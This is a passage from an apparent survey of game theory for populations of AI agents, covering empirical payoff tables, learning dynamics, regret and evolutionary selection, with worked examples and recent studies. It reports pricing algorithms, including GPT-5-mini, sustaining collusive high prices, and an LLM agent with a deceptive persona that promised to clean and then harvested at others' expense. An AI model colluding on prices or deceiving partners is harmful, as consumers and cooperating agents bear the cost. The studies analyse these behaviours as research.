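Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less work than filling the table. If no agent randomises, a check for 20 agents with five candidate strategies each requires simulating only the proposed combination and the 80 others in which one agent switches. Some search methods exploit this. Wang and Wellman use one in a three-player game that starts from the newest strategies and adds an older one only if some player would gain by switching to it.

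Guarantees also exist for partial tables, but they are weak. In a two-player game with 100 strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, 199 well-chosen simulations are enough to find a 0.5-Nash equilibrium, if each simulation gives the exact payoff. A player could still gain up to half the payoff range by switching strategies. Finding an exact equilibrium can require simulating all 10,000 strategy pairs.

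### How far sampling error can mislead

Simulated payoffs are averages of noisy results, so the table is slightly wrong. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that if every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, then any Nash equilibrium of the table is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game restricted to the same strategies.

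This is because a player compares only its current payoff and the payoff from switching. In the table, switching never gives a higher payoff. The table may overstate the current payoff by up to ε and understate the alternative by up to ε, so the true gain from switching is at most 2ε.

The remaining task is to make ε small. Wellman and colleagues give a sufficient number of simulations per combination,

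*m* ≥ *c*² ln(2*K*/δ) / (2ε²),

where *c* is the range of possible payoffs, *K* is the number of payoffs in the table and δ is the accepted probability that some payoff misses its target. Take two players with ten strategies each, which makes 200 payoffs, and let payoffs run from 0 to 1. To get all of them within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a modeller needs about 1,800 simulations of each combination, or 180,000 in total. Halving the error multiplies this by four.

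Running that many simulations is practical for simple programs but takes a lot of computation for language models. The formula is conservative because it has to cover the worst case. In one small auction game with payoffs spread over a range of 28, a related formula guaranteed only that 20 simulations per combination would bring estimated payoffs within about 5.6 of their true values. The equilibrium of the resulting table had a true regret of 0.01. This was a lucky sample, but resampling the same data also suggested an average regret of only 0.24.

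### When the choice of pricing algorithm is the game

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) applies the method to sellers that let software set their prices. In a well-known earlier experiment, two learning algorithms settled on high prices without communicating, but they needed about 1.5 million rounds and had identical settings. A real firm can choose a different algorithm or different settings if that would earn it more. Luo and colleagues model this choice as a game and ask whether firms would still pick software that keeps prices high.

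Luo and colleagues' main experiments use Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the last prices both sellers charged. The learning rate sets how far each new result shifts the estimate. They first trained 500 pairs of algorithms and sorted the resulting pricing policies into three groups. Competitive policies had barely learned to collude. Naively collusive policies kept prices high with their training partner but were vulnerable to an opponent designed to exploit them. Robustly collusive policies did well against both kinds of opponent.

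A firm's strategy is a choice of group and learning rate, and the firm then receives a random policy from that group. There are ten candidate strategies, including an untrained option. The simulations pair policies that did not train together and run them for 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months if prices change every 15 minutes. A collusion index measures the result, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

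| Setting | What firms choose in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Equal costs, 10,000 rounds | Both choose naively collusive policies with fast learning; in a second equilibrium, firms choose these 49% of the time and robustly collusive ones otherwise |
| Equal costs, 3,000 rounds | Robustly collusive with slow learning (83%) or competitive with fast learning (17%) |
| Unequal costs, 10,000 rounds | The low-cost firm chooses competitive policies; the high-cost firm chooses robustly collusive (76%) or naively collusive (24%) ones, with slow learning |

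With equal costs, collusion reached about 70% in the first equilibrium and about 50% in the second. Firms that choose their software purely for profit can therefore end up with high prices, even when the policies have never played each other before. Naively collusive policies survive because they learn fast enough to limit how long an opponent can exploit them. When there is less time to adapt, firms prefer policies that are robust from the start.

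When costs are unequal, the lower-cost firm gains more from undercutting, and Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists. Some collusion seems to remain, though. In their payoff table, which averages over all 10,000 rounds, profits are roughly a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with half in the first equal-cost equilibrium. Most of the extra profit goes to the lower-cost firm. The index was 76% in the earlier experiment, where costs were even more unequal but the algorithms had identical settings. Letting firms choose their settings appears to remove much of that collusion.

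A smaller experiment used GPT-5-mini as the pricing agent for 50 rounds with four possible prices. The six candidates differed in the strategic advice and the record of past play in the prompt. In the most profitable pairing, one model was advised to predict its rival's behaviour and respond, and saw a record of play against an opponent that copied its last move. The other received no advice and saw a record of play against a robustly collusive Q-learning policy. Each earned a profit of 0.31, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. Neither firm could gain by switching to another candidate.

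The same table suggests that competitive pricing may also be an equilibrium. If both firms use the model with no advice and no record, each earns 0.23, and to two decimal places none of the other candidates earns more against it. With 40 runs per pairing, the uncertainty is almost 0.01, so the data cannot show whether this is an exact equilibrium or only close to one. The experiment is good evidence that high prices can be stable between these agents. Whether firms would end up at high or competitive prices is the same problem as in the concert example.

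### Whether the table contains the strategies that matter

The error bound doesn't account for strategies that are missing from the table. If the candidates are poorly chosen, even unlimited simulations give an exact solution to the wrong game. Adding candidates doesn't always improve the solution. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies in which the equilibrium of the table has a regret of 3 in the full game when the table contains only the first strategy. Adding the second raises the regret to 4, adding the third raises it to 5, and adding the fourth lowers it to zero. A search for the most profitable deviation would have gone straight from the first strategy to the fourth, which is why step 5 matters so much.

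In the pricing study, Luo and colleagues partially tested their choice of candidate policies. When they limited the table to the two collusive groups and used more finely spaced learning rates, the naively collusive policies dropped out of the equilibrium, but collusion stayed at around 40%. This changed the conclusion about which policies produce collusion, but not the conclusion that collusion can be stable. Adding versions with more pessimistic initial profit estimates lowered collusion and drove all the original versions out of the equilibrium.

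The third test raises the most serious doubts about the method. Luo and colleagues also analysed a table of 13 candidates based on another algorithm, UCB, which favours prices that have earned high profits or that it has seldom tried. They then added a Q-learning candidate that started from random estimates. The new mixed equilibrium gave it a probability of 48%. Among the Q-learning candidates, no firm would have chosen the same strategy in equilibrium. An analyst who had dropped it for that reason would have misjudged the UCB market.

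All three tests add or swap candidates that the researchers thought of. A stronger test would train a new policy against the equilibrium mixture and check whether it earns more than the mixture does. It may well do so, since this kind of search has produced strategies that beat the best hand-written ones in several simulated trading games. If the search finds nothing better, the evidence for the equilibrium is stronger the more thorough the search was.

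Too wide a search causes the opposite problem. A policy that requires a million practice rounds against a rival's exact software counts as a profitable deviation, even though no firm could obtain it. The candidates should be the strategies that principals could build or buy, and for LLM agents this list changes with every model release. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt similar to one that had led older models to collude. Without a record of past play, GPT-5-mini mostly charged the competitive price. They could not repeat the original experiment because the older models were no longer available.

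## Learning dynamics and the failure to settle

A population's learning dynamics are the rule by which its agents change their strategies in response to experience. Depending on the game and the rule, play may reach an equilibrium quickly, or it may cycle or wander unpredictably for as long as it continues.

### Three speeds of change

An LLM agent's behaviour can change at three speeds. Within one conversation, the model's input includes everything that has happened so far, so an agent that has just lost an auction may bid differently in the next one even though the model has not changed. Between tasks, the principal or the surrounding software may edit the agent's prompt or the notes it carries over. Every few months, the developer may retrain or replace the model, which changes every agent that runs on it.

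The standard learning models fit the middle speed best. In most of the results below, players keep their strategies fixed for many rounds and then adjust them to the average payoffs, much as a principal looks at a week's results and rewrites the prompt. Within a conversation, an agent reacts to single moves, some of which succeed by luck, so a model of its behaviour needs random noise. Retraining fits worst, because a retrained agent can use strategies that nobody had listed, and because many agents change together, whereas in the learning models each player learns separately.

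Designers partly choose what an agent remembers. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) compared ways of handling memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ranging from no memory to a prompt that accumulates the whole history, and concluded that selective recall is crucial for consistent long-run strategies.

### A learning rule in matching pennies

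Economists developed experience-weighted attraction to describe how people learn in games. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, use a simplified version. Each player keeps a score *Q*ᵢ for every action *i*, called its attraction, and updates it by

*Q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − α)*Q*ᵢ(*t*) + *U*ᵢ(*t*),

where *U*ᵢ(*t*) is the average payoff that action *i* would earn against the others' current strategies. The player then chooses action *i* with probability

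*x*ᵢ(*t*) = exp(β*Q*ᵢ(*t*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*ₖ(*t*)).

The parameter α is the rate of memory loss. At α = 0 the player weighs all past rounds equally, and at α = 1 only the latest round counts. The intensity of choice, β, sets how strongly a difference in scores affects behaviour. When α = 0, the rule is called multiplicative weights, because each update multiplies each action's probability by exp(β*U*ᵢ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As the steps shrink, this rule approaches the replicator equation of evolutionary biology.

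In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the choices are the same, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. In this example, α = 0 and β = 1, and the matcher starts with a 60% chance of choosing heads and the mismatcher with a 50% chance.

The matcher has no reason to change yet, since heads and tails give it the same average payoff against an even split. The mismatcher would average 0.4 from heads and 0.6 from tails, so it multiplies its odds of heads by exp(−0.2), and its chance of heads falls to 45%. Tails now has the higher average payoff for the matcher too, so the matcher starts shifting toward tails.

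| Round | Matcher's chance of heads | Mismatcher's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 40% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |
| 7 | 30% | 51% |
| 9 | 35% | 70% |
| 11 | 57% | 78% |
| 14 | 84% | 53% |

After 14 rounds, the players have circled the equilibrium once and ended up further from it. The matcher's lean towards heads has grown from 10 points to 34. A smaller β slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) runs the same rule on rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, and after 2,000 steps one player's chance of rock has drifted from 40% to 14%. The rule does converge in a coordination game.

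Forgetting can make players spiral towards equilibrium instead of away from it. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round multiplies the players' distance from it (measured in log odds) by about √((1 − α)² + β²/4), where α is the fraction of memory lost each round. With β = 1, this factor is 1.12 if α = 0, so the players move away from equilibrium, and 0.94 if α = 0.2, so they settle.

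The agents do not always settle at a Nash equilibrium, though. The attractions stop changing when *Q*ᵢ = *U*ᵢ/α, and substituting this into the choice formula gives the quantal response formula with λ = β/α. In matching pennies, the quantal response and Nash equilibria coincide because of the game's symmetry, but in other games an agent that forgets quickly may settle far from its best reply.

### What low regret guarantees

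Regret over a run of play measures how well an agent has learned. It is the difference between what the agent earned in *T* rounds and what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

*R*ᵢ(*T*) = maxₐ Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*)) − Σ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*)).

In the first 14 rounds above, the matcher earns an expected total of 7.14 and would have earned 7.64 by always choosing heads, so its regret is 0.5. A rule is "no-regret" if *R*ᵢ(*T*)/*T* falls to zero as play goes on, whatever the opponents do. Multiplicative weights has this property if β shrinks at a suitable rate as the number of rounds grows.

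When every player has no regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution *p* over combinations of actions such that

Σ *p*(*s*) [*u*ᵢ(*s*) − *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every player *i* and every fixed action *a*. The proof is short, because if *p* is the share of rounds in which each combination occurred, the inequality just states that regret per round is at most zero. It is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium, in which a player must also have no reason to deviate after hearing its own recommendation.

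The difference can be large. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat. Every round is a draw, and any fixed action would also have broken even, so neither has any regret. Yet either player could win every round by noticing the pattern.

Low regret isn't always good for the group either. In the four-agent shared service, restraint lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 a round, so an agent that shows restraint in *K* rounds has a regret of 0.5*K*. For no-regret agents, the share of rounds with restraint must therefore shrink toward zero, even though they would all be better off if they all kept it.

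The regret formula also holds the other agents' moves fixed, although they might have responded to a different choice. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that these responses can give a repeated game different equilibria from the one-shot game. Two agents that cooperate because each would retaliate against defection have high regret under the formula, even if neither could gain by defecting.

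Low regret does not imply that play settles. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. In continuous time, total regret under these rules never exceeds a fixed bound, yet play may keep returning to earlier positions or become chaotic.

### Random games with many moves and many players

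To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves per player. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and kept them fixed while the players learned. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the two players' payoffs from the same outcome, from −1 for a zero-sum game to 0 for unrelated payoffs.

Some games reached a fixed point, where strategies stop changing. Others ended in a cycle or in chaos. In chaos, strategies never repeat, and even the smallest difference in starting positions eventually makes a forecast worthless. Short memory and nearly zero-sum payoffs favoured fixed points, while long memory and unrelated payoffs favoured cycles and chaos. Play was most irregular at Γ ≈ −0.6 with almost no memory loss, and Galla and Farmer say they do not know why. In one such game, a move could be very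 likely for a while and then fall to a probability of 10⁻⁷². Payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods.

For a given Γ, the ratio α/β largely determines which behaviour occurs. Laboratory experiments with people suggest a ratio of about 0.03, which could put human learning in or near the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. This extrapolation is uncertain because the ratio varied considerably between experiments and the games had few moves.

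Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to *p* players. With unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, learning settles on a unique fixed point only if

α/β > √((*p* − 1)*e*), where *e* ≈ 2.718.

The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. These values depend on how the payoffs are scaled, but the growth with the number of players, *p*, does not. The threshold grows because each player's payoffs depend on the strategies of *p* − 1 others. Small, unrelated disturbances in those strategies have a combined effect that grows with √(*p* − 1), and players must forget faster to damp it. Since λ = β/α, agents in a large stable population must also respond less sharply to their payoffs.

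With more players, the dynamics still depend on how competitive the game is. When payoffs are positively correlated, a low α/β leads to several fixed points instead of chaos, and the starting position determines which one the players reach. Any memory loss stabilises learning in two-player zero-sum games, but learning in zero-sum games with three or more players can be chaotic.

The evidence for large populations is mostly mathematical. A game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five players, with 50 moves each for two players and 4 each for five. The stable region did shrink as they added players, but play in the five-player games settled more often than the formula predicts, probably because the formula assumes each player has unlimited moves.

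### Whether any rule always reaches equilibrium

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that some learning rules can never guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. TheIR result covers every continuous rule that computes the players' next strategies from their current ones, without memory or chance. The proof uses a game with three actions per player whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategy combinations is solid, with no hole. A rule that drew the whole space onto the loop would have to deform a solid into a ring without tearing it, which is impossible, so the long-run behaviour must include something other than the equilibria.

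The problem remains even if we accept approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, numerical results extend the theorem to ε-Nash equilibria for ε up to about 0.09. The theorem doesn't cover random rules, some of which do converge to approximate equilibria.

How much the theorem excludes depends on what "converge" means. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, separate three definitions, each stricter than the one before:

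- **Convergence.** Play from every starting point ends at some Nash equilibrium.
- **Uniform convergence.** In addition, some single measure of progress falls all the way until play reaches an equilibrium. This excludes rules under which small disturbances could carry play from one equilibrium to another and back again.
- **Global convergence.** In addition, this measure has the same value at all connected equilibria, such as every point on the loop.

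The theorem excludes only global convergence. Under the two weaker definitions, every game has a convergent rule, and a very simple one works: pick one Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it.

The straight-line rule requires someone to find an equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues show that any equilibrium on a given line can be found quickly. If a computer could quickly work out even one step of the rule, it could extend that step into a line and search the line for an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so even a single step is probably too hard to compute in some games. They conjecture that every convergent rule has this problem, and show that a common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

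When play does not settle at a point, a modeller can still predict the region it ends up in. Abbadi and colleagues prove that the pure outcomes in any stable region must be closed under profitable deviations, meaning that no player can gain by a change that leads outside that set of outcomes. If each player in matching pennies had a third option that always had a lower payoff than heads and tails, learning would end up among the original four outcomes, though it might circle there indefinitely. But in one of their three-player games, play drifts away from such a closed set, so knowing which outcomes each player prefers is not always enough to predict where play will end up. The modeller may also need the sizes of the payoffs.

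### Structured games, networks and averages

Most markets and services have structure, so random payoffs describe them poorly. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) applies the same learning rule to all games with two players and two actions. The payoffs that the players compare can be ordered in 16 ways, and only two of these produce a cycle of best replies like the one in matching pennies. Fast learners cycle or become chaotic in those games, but reach a point close to a Nash equilibrium in the others. The shared service is also stable, however many agents use it, because an agent always does better by taking more.

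Galla and Farmer argue that any particular game is a possible draw from their random ensemble, so its Γ and the players' learning parameters indicate how it will behave. This argument is weak for structured games, because two games with the same Γ can have very different best replies. Looking directly for cycles of best replies is a better check. Contests between spammers and filters are likely to have such cycles, since each side gains by doing what the other does not expect.

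The many-player result also assumes that everyone affects everyone else. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, let each agent play only against its neighbours in a network. Their learning rule has an exploration rate *T*, which corresponds to α/β above. They prove that play converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium if, for every agent,

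*T* > δ × (number of neighbours),

where δ is the most that one neighbour's change of action can alter the agent's payoff from any action. The total number of agents does not appear. On a ring, everyone has two neighbours whether there are five agents or 5,000. If everyone is connected to everyone, the number of neighbours is one less than the population, and the instability returns.

The guarantee covers only rather noisy agents. On a ring where each neighbour contributes between 0 and 1 to an agent's payoff, δ can be 1, and *T* must then exceed 2. With two actions, such an agent would choose the better one less than 73% of the time, even if its payoff were 2 and the other's were 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less noisy agents may also settle. If every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any positive exploration rate is enough.

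Play that never settles may be acceptable if its average is predictable, as it often is in two-player zero-sum games. Mertikopoulos's *Regret, equilibrium, and learning in games* describes the classical result that time-averaged play under no-regret learning converges to equilibrium in these games. Even the outward spiral in the table averages 50% heads for the matcher and 55% for the mismatcher over its first 14 rounds. Outside zero-sum games, the general guarantee is only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

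Averages are enough for a principal that cares about total profit over a long period, but the provider of a shared service also needs to know how load varies over time. If demand alternates hourly between 20% and 160% of capacity, the average load is only 90%, but the service fails every other hour.

Designers can also look for learning rules that make agents' current strategies converge, not just their average over time. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) tests such a rule on three small games where a widely used rule stalls, and finds that it converges at close to the rate the theory predicts. This helps a firm that controls all the learners, but independent principals can choose other rules.

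### Whether LLM agents have low regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and several other models of the time in repeated games. The models never saw the payoff table. After each round, the prompt listed what every action would have earned so far, and the model chose the probability of playing each action in the next round. The games included six standard two-player types, with 20 runs of each, and 100 random games with three or four players. In most cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and it was often lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms.

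The good results did not extend to every opponent. In one test, an adversary looked at the probabilities GPT-4 had chosen, then assigned a loss of 10 to the action GPT-4 favoured and 0 to the other. An agent that puts all its probability on one action each round loses 10 every round against this adversary, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average. Park and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, which would mean that it never learned to avoid the loss. They also could not rule this out for a noisy sequence in which the better action alternated.

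In another sequence, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. With the full history in its prompt, GPT-4 did better than any fixed action. When the prompt gave only the total loss for each action, which hides the alternation, GPT-4's regret was much higher than that of the standard algorithms. Shortening an agent's notes to save money may therefore change how it learns.

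Retraining can also lower regret. Park and colleagues trained small models on a regret score, without telling them the correct actions, and these models achieved low regret on the sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this approach to swap regret, which compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing each action with another every time it was played. When all players have low swap regret, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium. The analysis covers a single-layer model, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a commercial one.

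The agents in these experiments have an advantage because they see what other bids would have earned. A deployed agent usually sees only what its own bid earned, so it learns more slowly. The models are also several generations old.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives a stronger guarantee than earlier work, under stronger assumptions. Kang models an LLM agent that infers its opponents' strategies from the history, samples a guess from its beliefs and responds to it, and proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game without retraining. In simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, agents that predicted only the next move could reach equilibria of a single round. Agents that inferred whole strategies and compared long-run plans could also sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards.

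The theorem requires each agent to give some weight from the start to the strategies its opponents actually use, which is hard to check when those opponents run on unfamiliar models. It also excludes games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where learners are most likely to cycle.

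## Selection among kinds of agent

A population of agents can change even if no agent learns, because users can switch to the kinds that seem to work. This process is called selection, and the standard models of it come from evolutionary biology.

### How copying changes the mix

Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population that uses type *i*, *f*ᵢ the average payoff of that type against the current mix, and φ the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation is

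d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − φ).

Types of agent that earn more than average become more common, and the others become rarer. Han and colleagues point out that multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes the speed of this process but not its path.

A version with separate generations, in which each type's new share is *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/φ, is easier to compute by hand. Suppose random groups of four use the shared service, and a share *x* of all assistants always show restraint. A restrained assistant has 3*x* restrained partners on average, so it earns 2(1 + 3*x*)/4 = 0.5 + 1.5*x*. An unrestrained one earns 1 + 1.5*x*.

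| Generation | Share showing restraint | Restrained payoff | Unrestrained payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 41.7% | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 33.1% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

Users who copy success make the whole population poorer, because what succeeds is taking more than others do.

Real users see only a few other people's results and may misjudge them. The Fermi rule allows for this. A user with payoff πᵢ picks a random peer with payoff πⱼ and copies the peer with probability

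1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))).

The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, users copy a peer with 50% probability regardless of payoffs, and the shares drift at random. At a very high β, users copy anyone who did better. With β = 1 and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, restraint lowers a user's payoff by 0.25 in groups of four. A user whose assistant shows restraint then copies an unrestrained peer 56% of the time, and the reverse happens 44% of the time. The restrained share falls from 50% to 46.9% and then to 43.8%, much more slowly than in the table.

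Imitation cannot bring back a type that has died out. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, a study of emotions in social dilemmas, therefore gives agents a small chance of switching type at random, which is called mutation. Most models of this kind do the same.

### When a population resists newcomers

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small number of newcomers with any other strategy. For games between pairs, write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the payoff of strategy *s* against strategy *t*. Then *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *t*, either

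*u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*t*, *s*), or *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*t*, *s*) and *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*t*, *t*).

Newcomers either do worse than established agents against the established strategy, or do equally well against it but worse than established agents against other newcomers. This condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, which allows newcomers that do equally well in both cases.

The requirement that newcomers be few matters because a larger group can spread where a few would die out. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), two players that always defect earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat player, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, earns only 9 against a constant defector, so a few such players die out. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Once they make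 up more than 1/17 of the population, about 6%, they earn more on average than the defectors and spread. A population of defectors could therefore withstand a few users experimenting with tit-for-tat but be overturned by a software update that switches a tenth of all users to it overnight.

### Three dilemmas and 512 users

Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in their copying experiment. Each model wrote strategies under collective instructions, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and under selfish ones, with words such as "opportunistic". The model first described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a program. Each combination of model, instruction and game had 512 programs, for a total of 9,216. A program did not change once written, but it could respond to how many others had shown restraint.

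The assistants played the public goods game, the threshold game and a game about a shared stock, such as a forest. In the stock game, an unrestrained agent takes twice as much as a restrained one. The stock regrows, but a full stock disappears for good if everyone takes the larger amount.

In each generation, every user's assistant played at least four games in random groups. Users then applied the Fermi rule with β = 1. A user who switched got a random program from the matching set, not the peer's own program. The model and the instruction each mutated with a probability of 0.25%. The results below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare efficiency is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

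| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, welfare efficiency equals the share of choices in which agents hold back, so agents in the large groups almost never held back. The 23% in the threshold game is no better, since efficiency would be 24% if all 64 agents took as much as they could. That figure is above zero because the worst outcome is for 31 agents to hold back and just miss the threshold of 32. Selfish GPT strategies made up 65% of the population in large public goods groups and 80% in large threshold groups.

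The instruction alone did not determine how an assistant behaved. Gemini's selfish programs often began with restraint, and groups made up only of these programs did well in the public goods game. In the stock game, all three models responded to the word "collective" by writing programs closer to the selfish programs than to those written for the other three collective words.

### How much group selection explains

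Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some groups consist only of collective users. If these groups do much better than the rest, collective users can spread even though they do worse than selfish users within mixed groups. When half the population is collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, compared with one in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

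Groups that happen to contain only restrained agents cannot make selection favour restraint if agents behave the same way whatever others do. The hand calculation above already includes groups in which all four agents hold back, and restraint still loses. Group selection can favour restraint only if agents respond to what others do, so that one selfish member can cause cooperation to break down and lose its own share of the benefits.

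Two checks by Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection had less effect than they propose. When each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groups mattered less, but the share of collective users changed by at most two percentage points. They also varied the strength of selection, β. Without selection, random mutation would keep the collective share at about 50% on average. In public goods games with groups of four, the share was 53% at β = 0.25, 40% at β = 1 and 18% at β = 4. If selection had favoured collective users, their share should have risen with β.

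Small groups still protected cooperation. Even at β = 4, welfare in those public goods groups was 49%, compared with 1% in groups of 64. Many programs written under selfish instructions also hold back while enough others do, which seems to have sustained restraint in groups of four. In the stock game at β = 4, welfare reached 94% even though Gemini's selfish programs took over 87% of the population.

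Willis and colleagues caution that their results generalise only so far because the agents in their model are anonymous, run fixed programs and have only two possible actions. The users in the model also have no brand loyalty or switching costs and care only about payoffs. The large-group result still held at every strength of selection they tried. It is good evidence that copying success can erode restraint, but the size of the loss depends on the payoff formula. In the public goods game, an agent gets back less of what it gives up through restraint as the group grows. The problem would be weaker in a service where each agent benefited more from its own restraint.

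### Where cooperation survives

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found that aggressive agents rarely took over. Four models from three companies wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each population had 12 agents, four of each kind, all with strategies from the same model. The simulation was a Moran process, in which one agent was copied and another removed at each step until only one kind was left. Successful agents were more likely to be copied.

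If chance alone decided the winner, aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents would each win a third of the runs. Aggressive agents won 2% to 27%, depending on the model and the style of prompt. Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, but this is weaker evidence of an advantage over neutral agents than it seems, because most neutral strategies also cooperated. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard prompt, the two kinds cooperated fully with each other and won 49% and 48% of runs, so chance largely decided which of them won.

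Mistakes removed most of cooperation's advantage. When 10% of moves were reversed at random, aggressive agents won more often than without mistakes in all 12 combinations. When they also started with eight of the 12 places, they won 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in this study, yet its selfish strategies dominated two of the large-group games of Willis and colleagues. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the copying process explains the difference. The number of players per game is a more likely cause. In a two-player game, an agent can punish a defector by no longer cooperating, which cuts the defector's payoff from 5 to 1. In a shared service with 64 agents, an assistant that stops limiting its use lowers a free-rider's payoff by only 0.03, and every other agent loses the same amount. The studies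 also differ in other ways, such as matches of 1,000 rounds instead of 20, so only an experiment that varies one feature at a time could identify the cause.

The effect of communication depends on the number of players in a similar way. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave agents based on Gemma-3-12B a neutral, deceptive or benevolent persona and had them play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which 10% of moves were reversed. The table shows the agents' average payoffs per round, apparently from the games in which they could exchange messages.

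| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every type, so under the replicator equation any population that includes some of them becomes fully benevolent. From equal thirds, the deceptive share falls to 25% and the benevolent share rises to 39% in two generations. Honest agents could use messages to explain that a defection was an accident, and their partners became more forgiving. Benevolent agents have only a small lead over neutral ones. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games to allow for chance, a benevolent population was stable in 70% of resamples. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86%.

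Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or cleaned up the waste that reduced the harvest. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested. The others could not exclude it from the apples, so cleaning less would have hurt them too.

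### Traits that nobody selected

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied selection without strategic interaction. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other had no fine but charged 1 unit per token of output. Each bankrupt agent was replaced by a new one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. The agents were never told the payment rule or how they had done.

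A third condition removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. This neutral control matters because the model that rewrites the prompts may tend to change them in a particular direction even without selection.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
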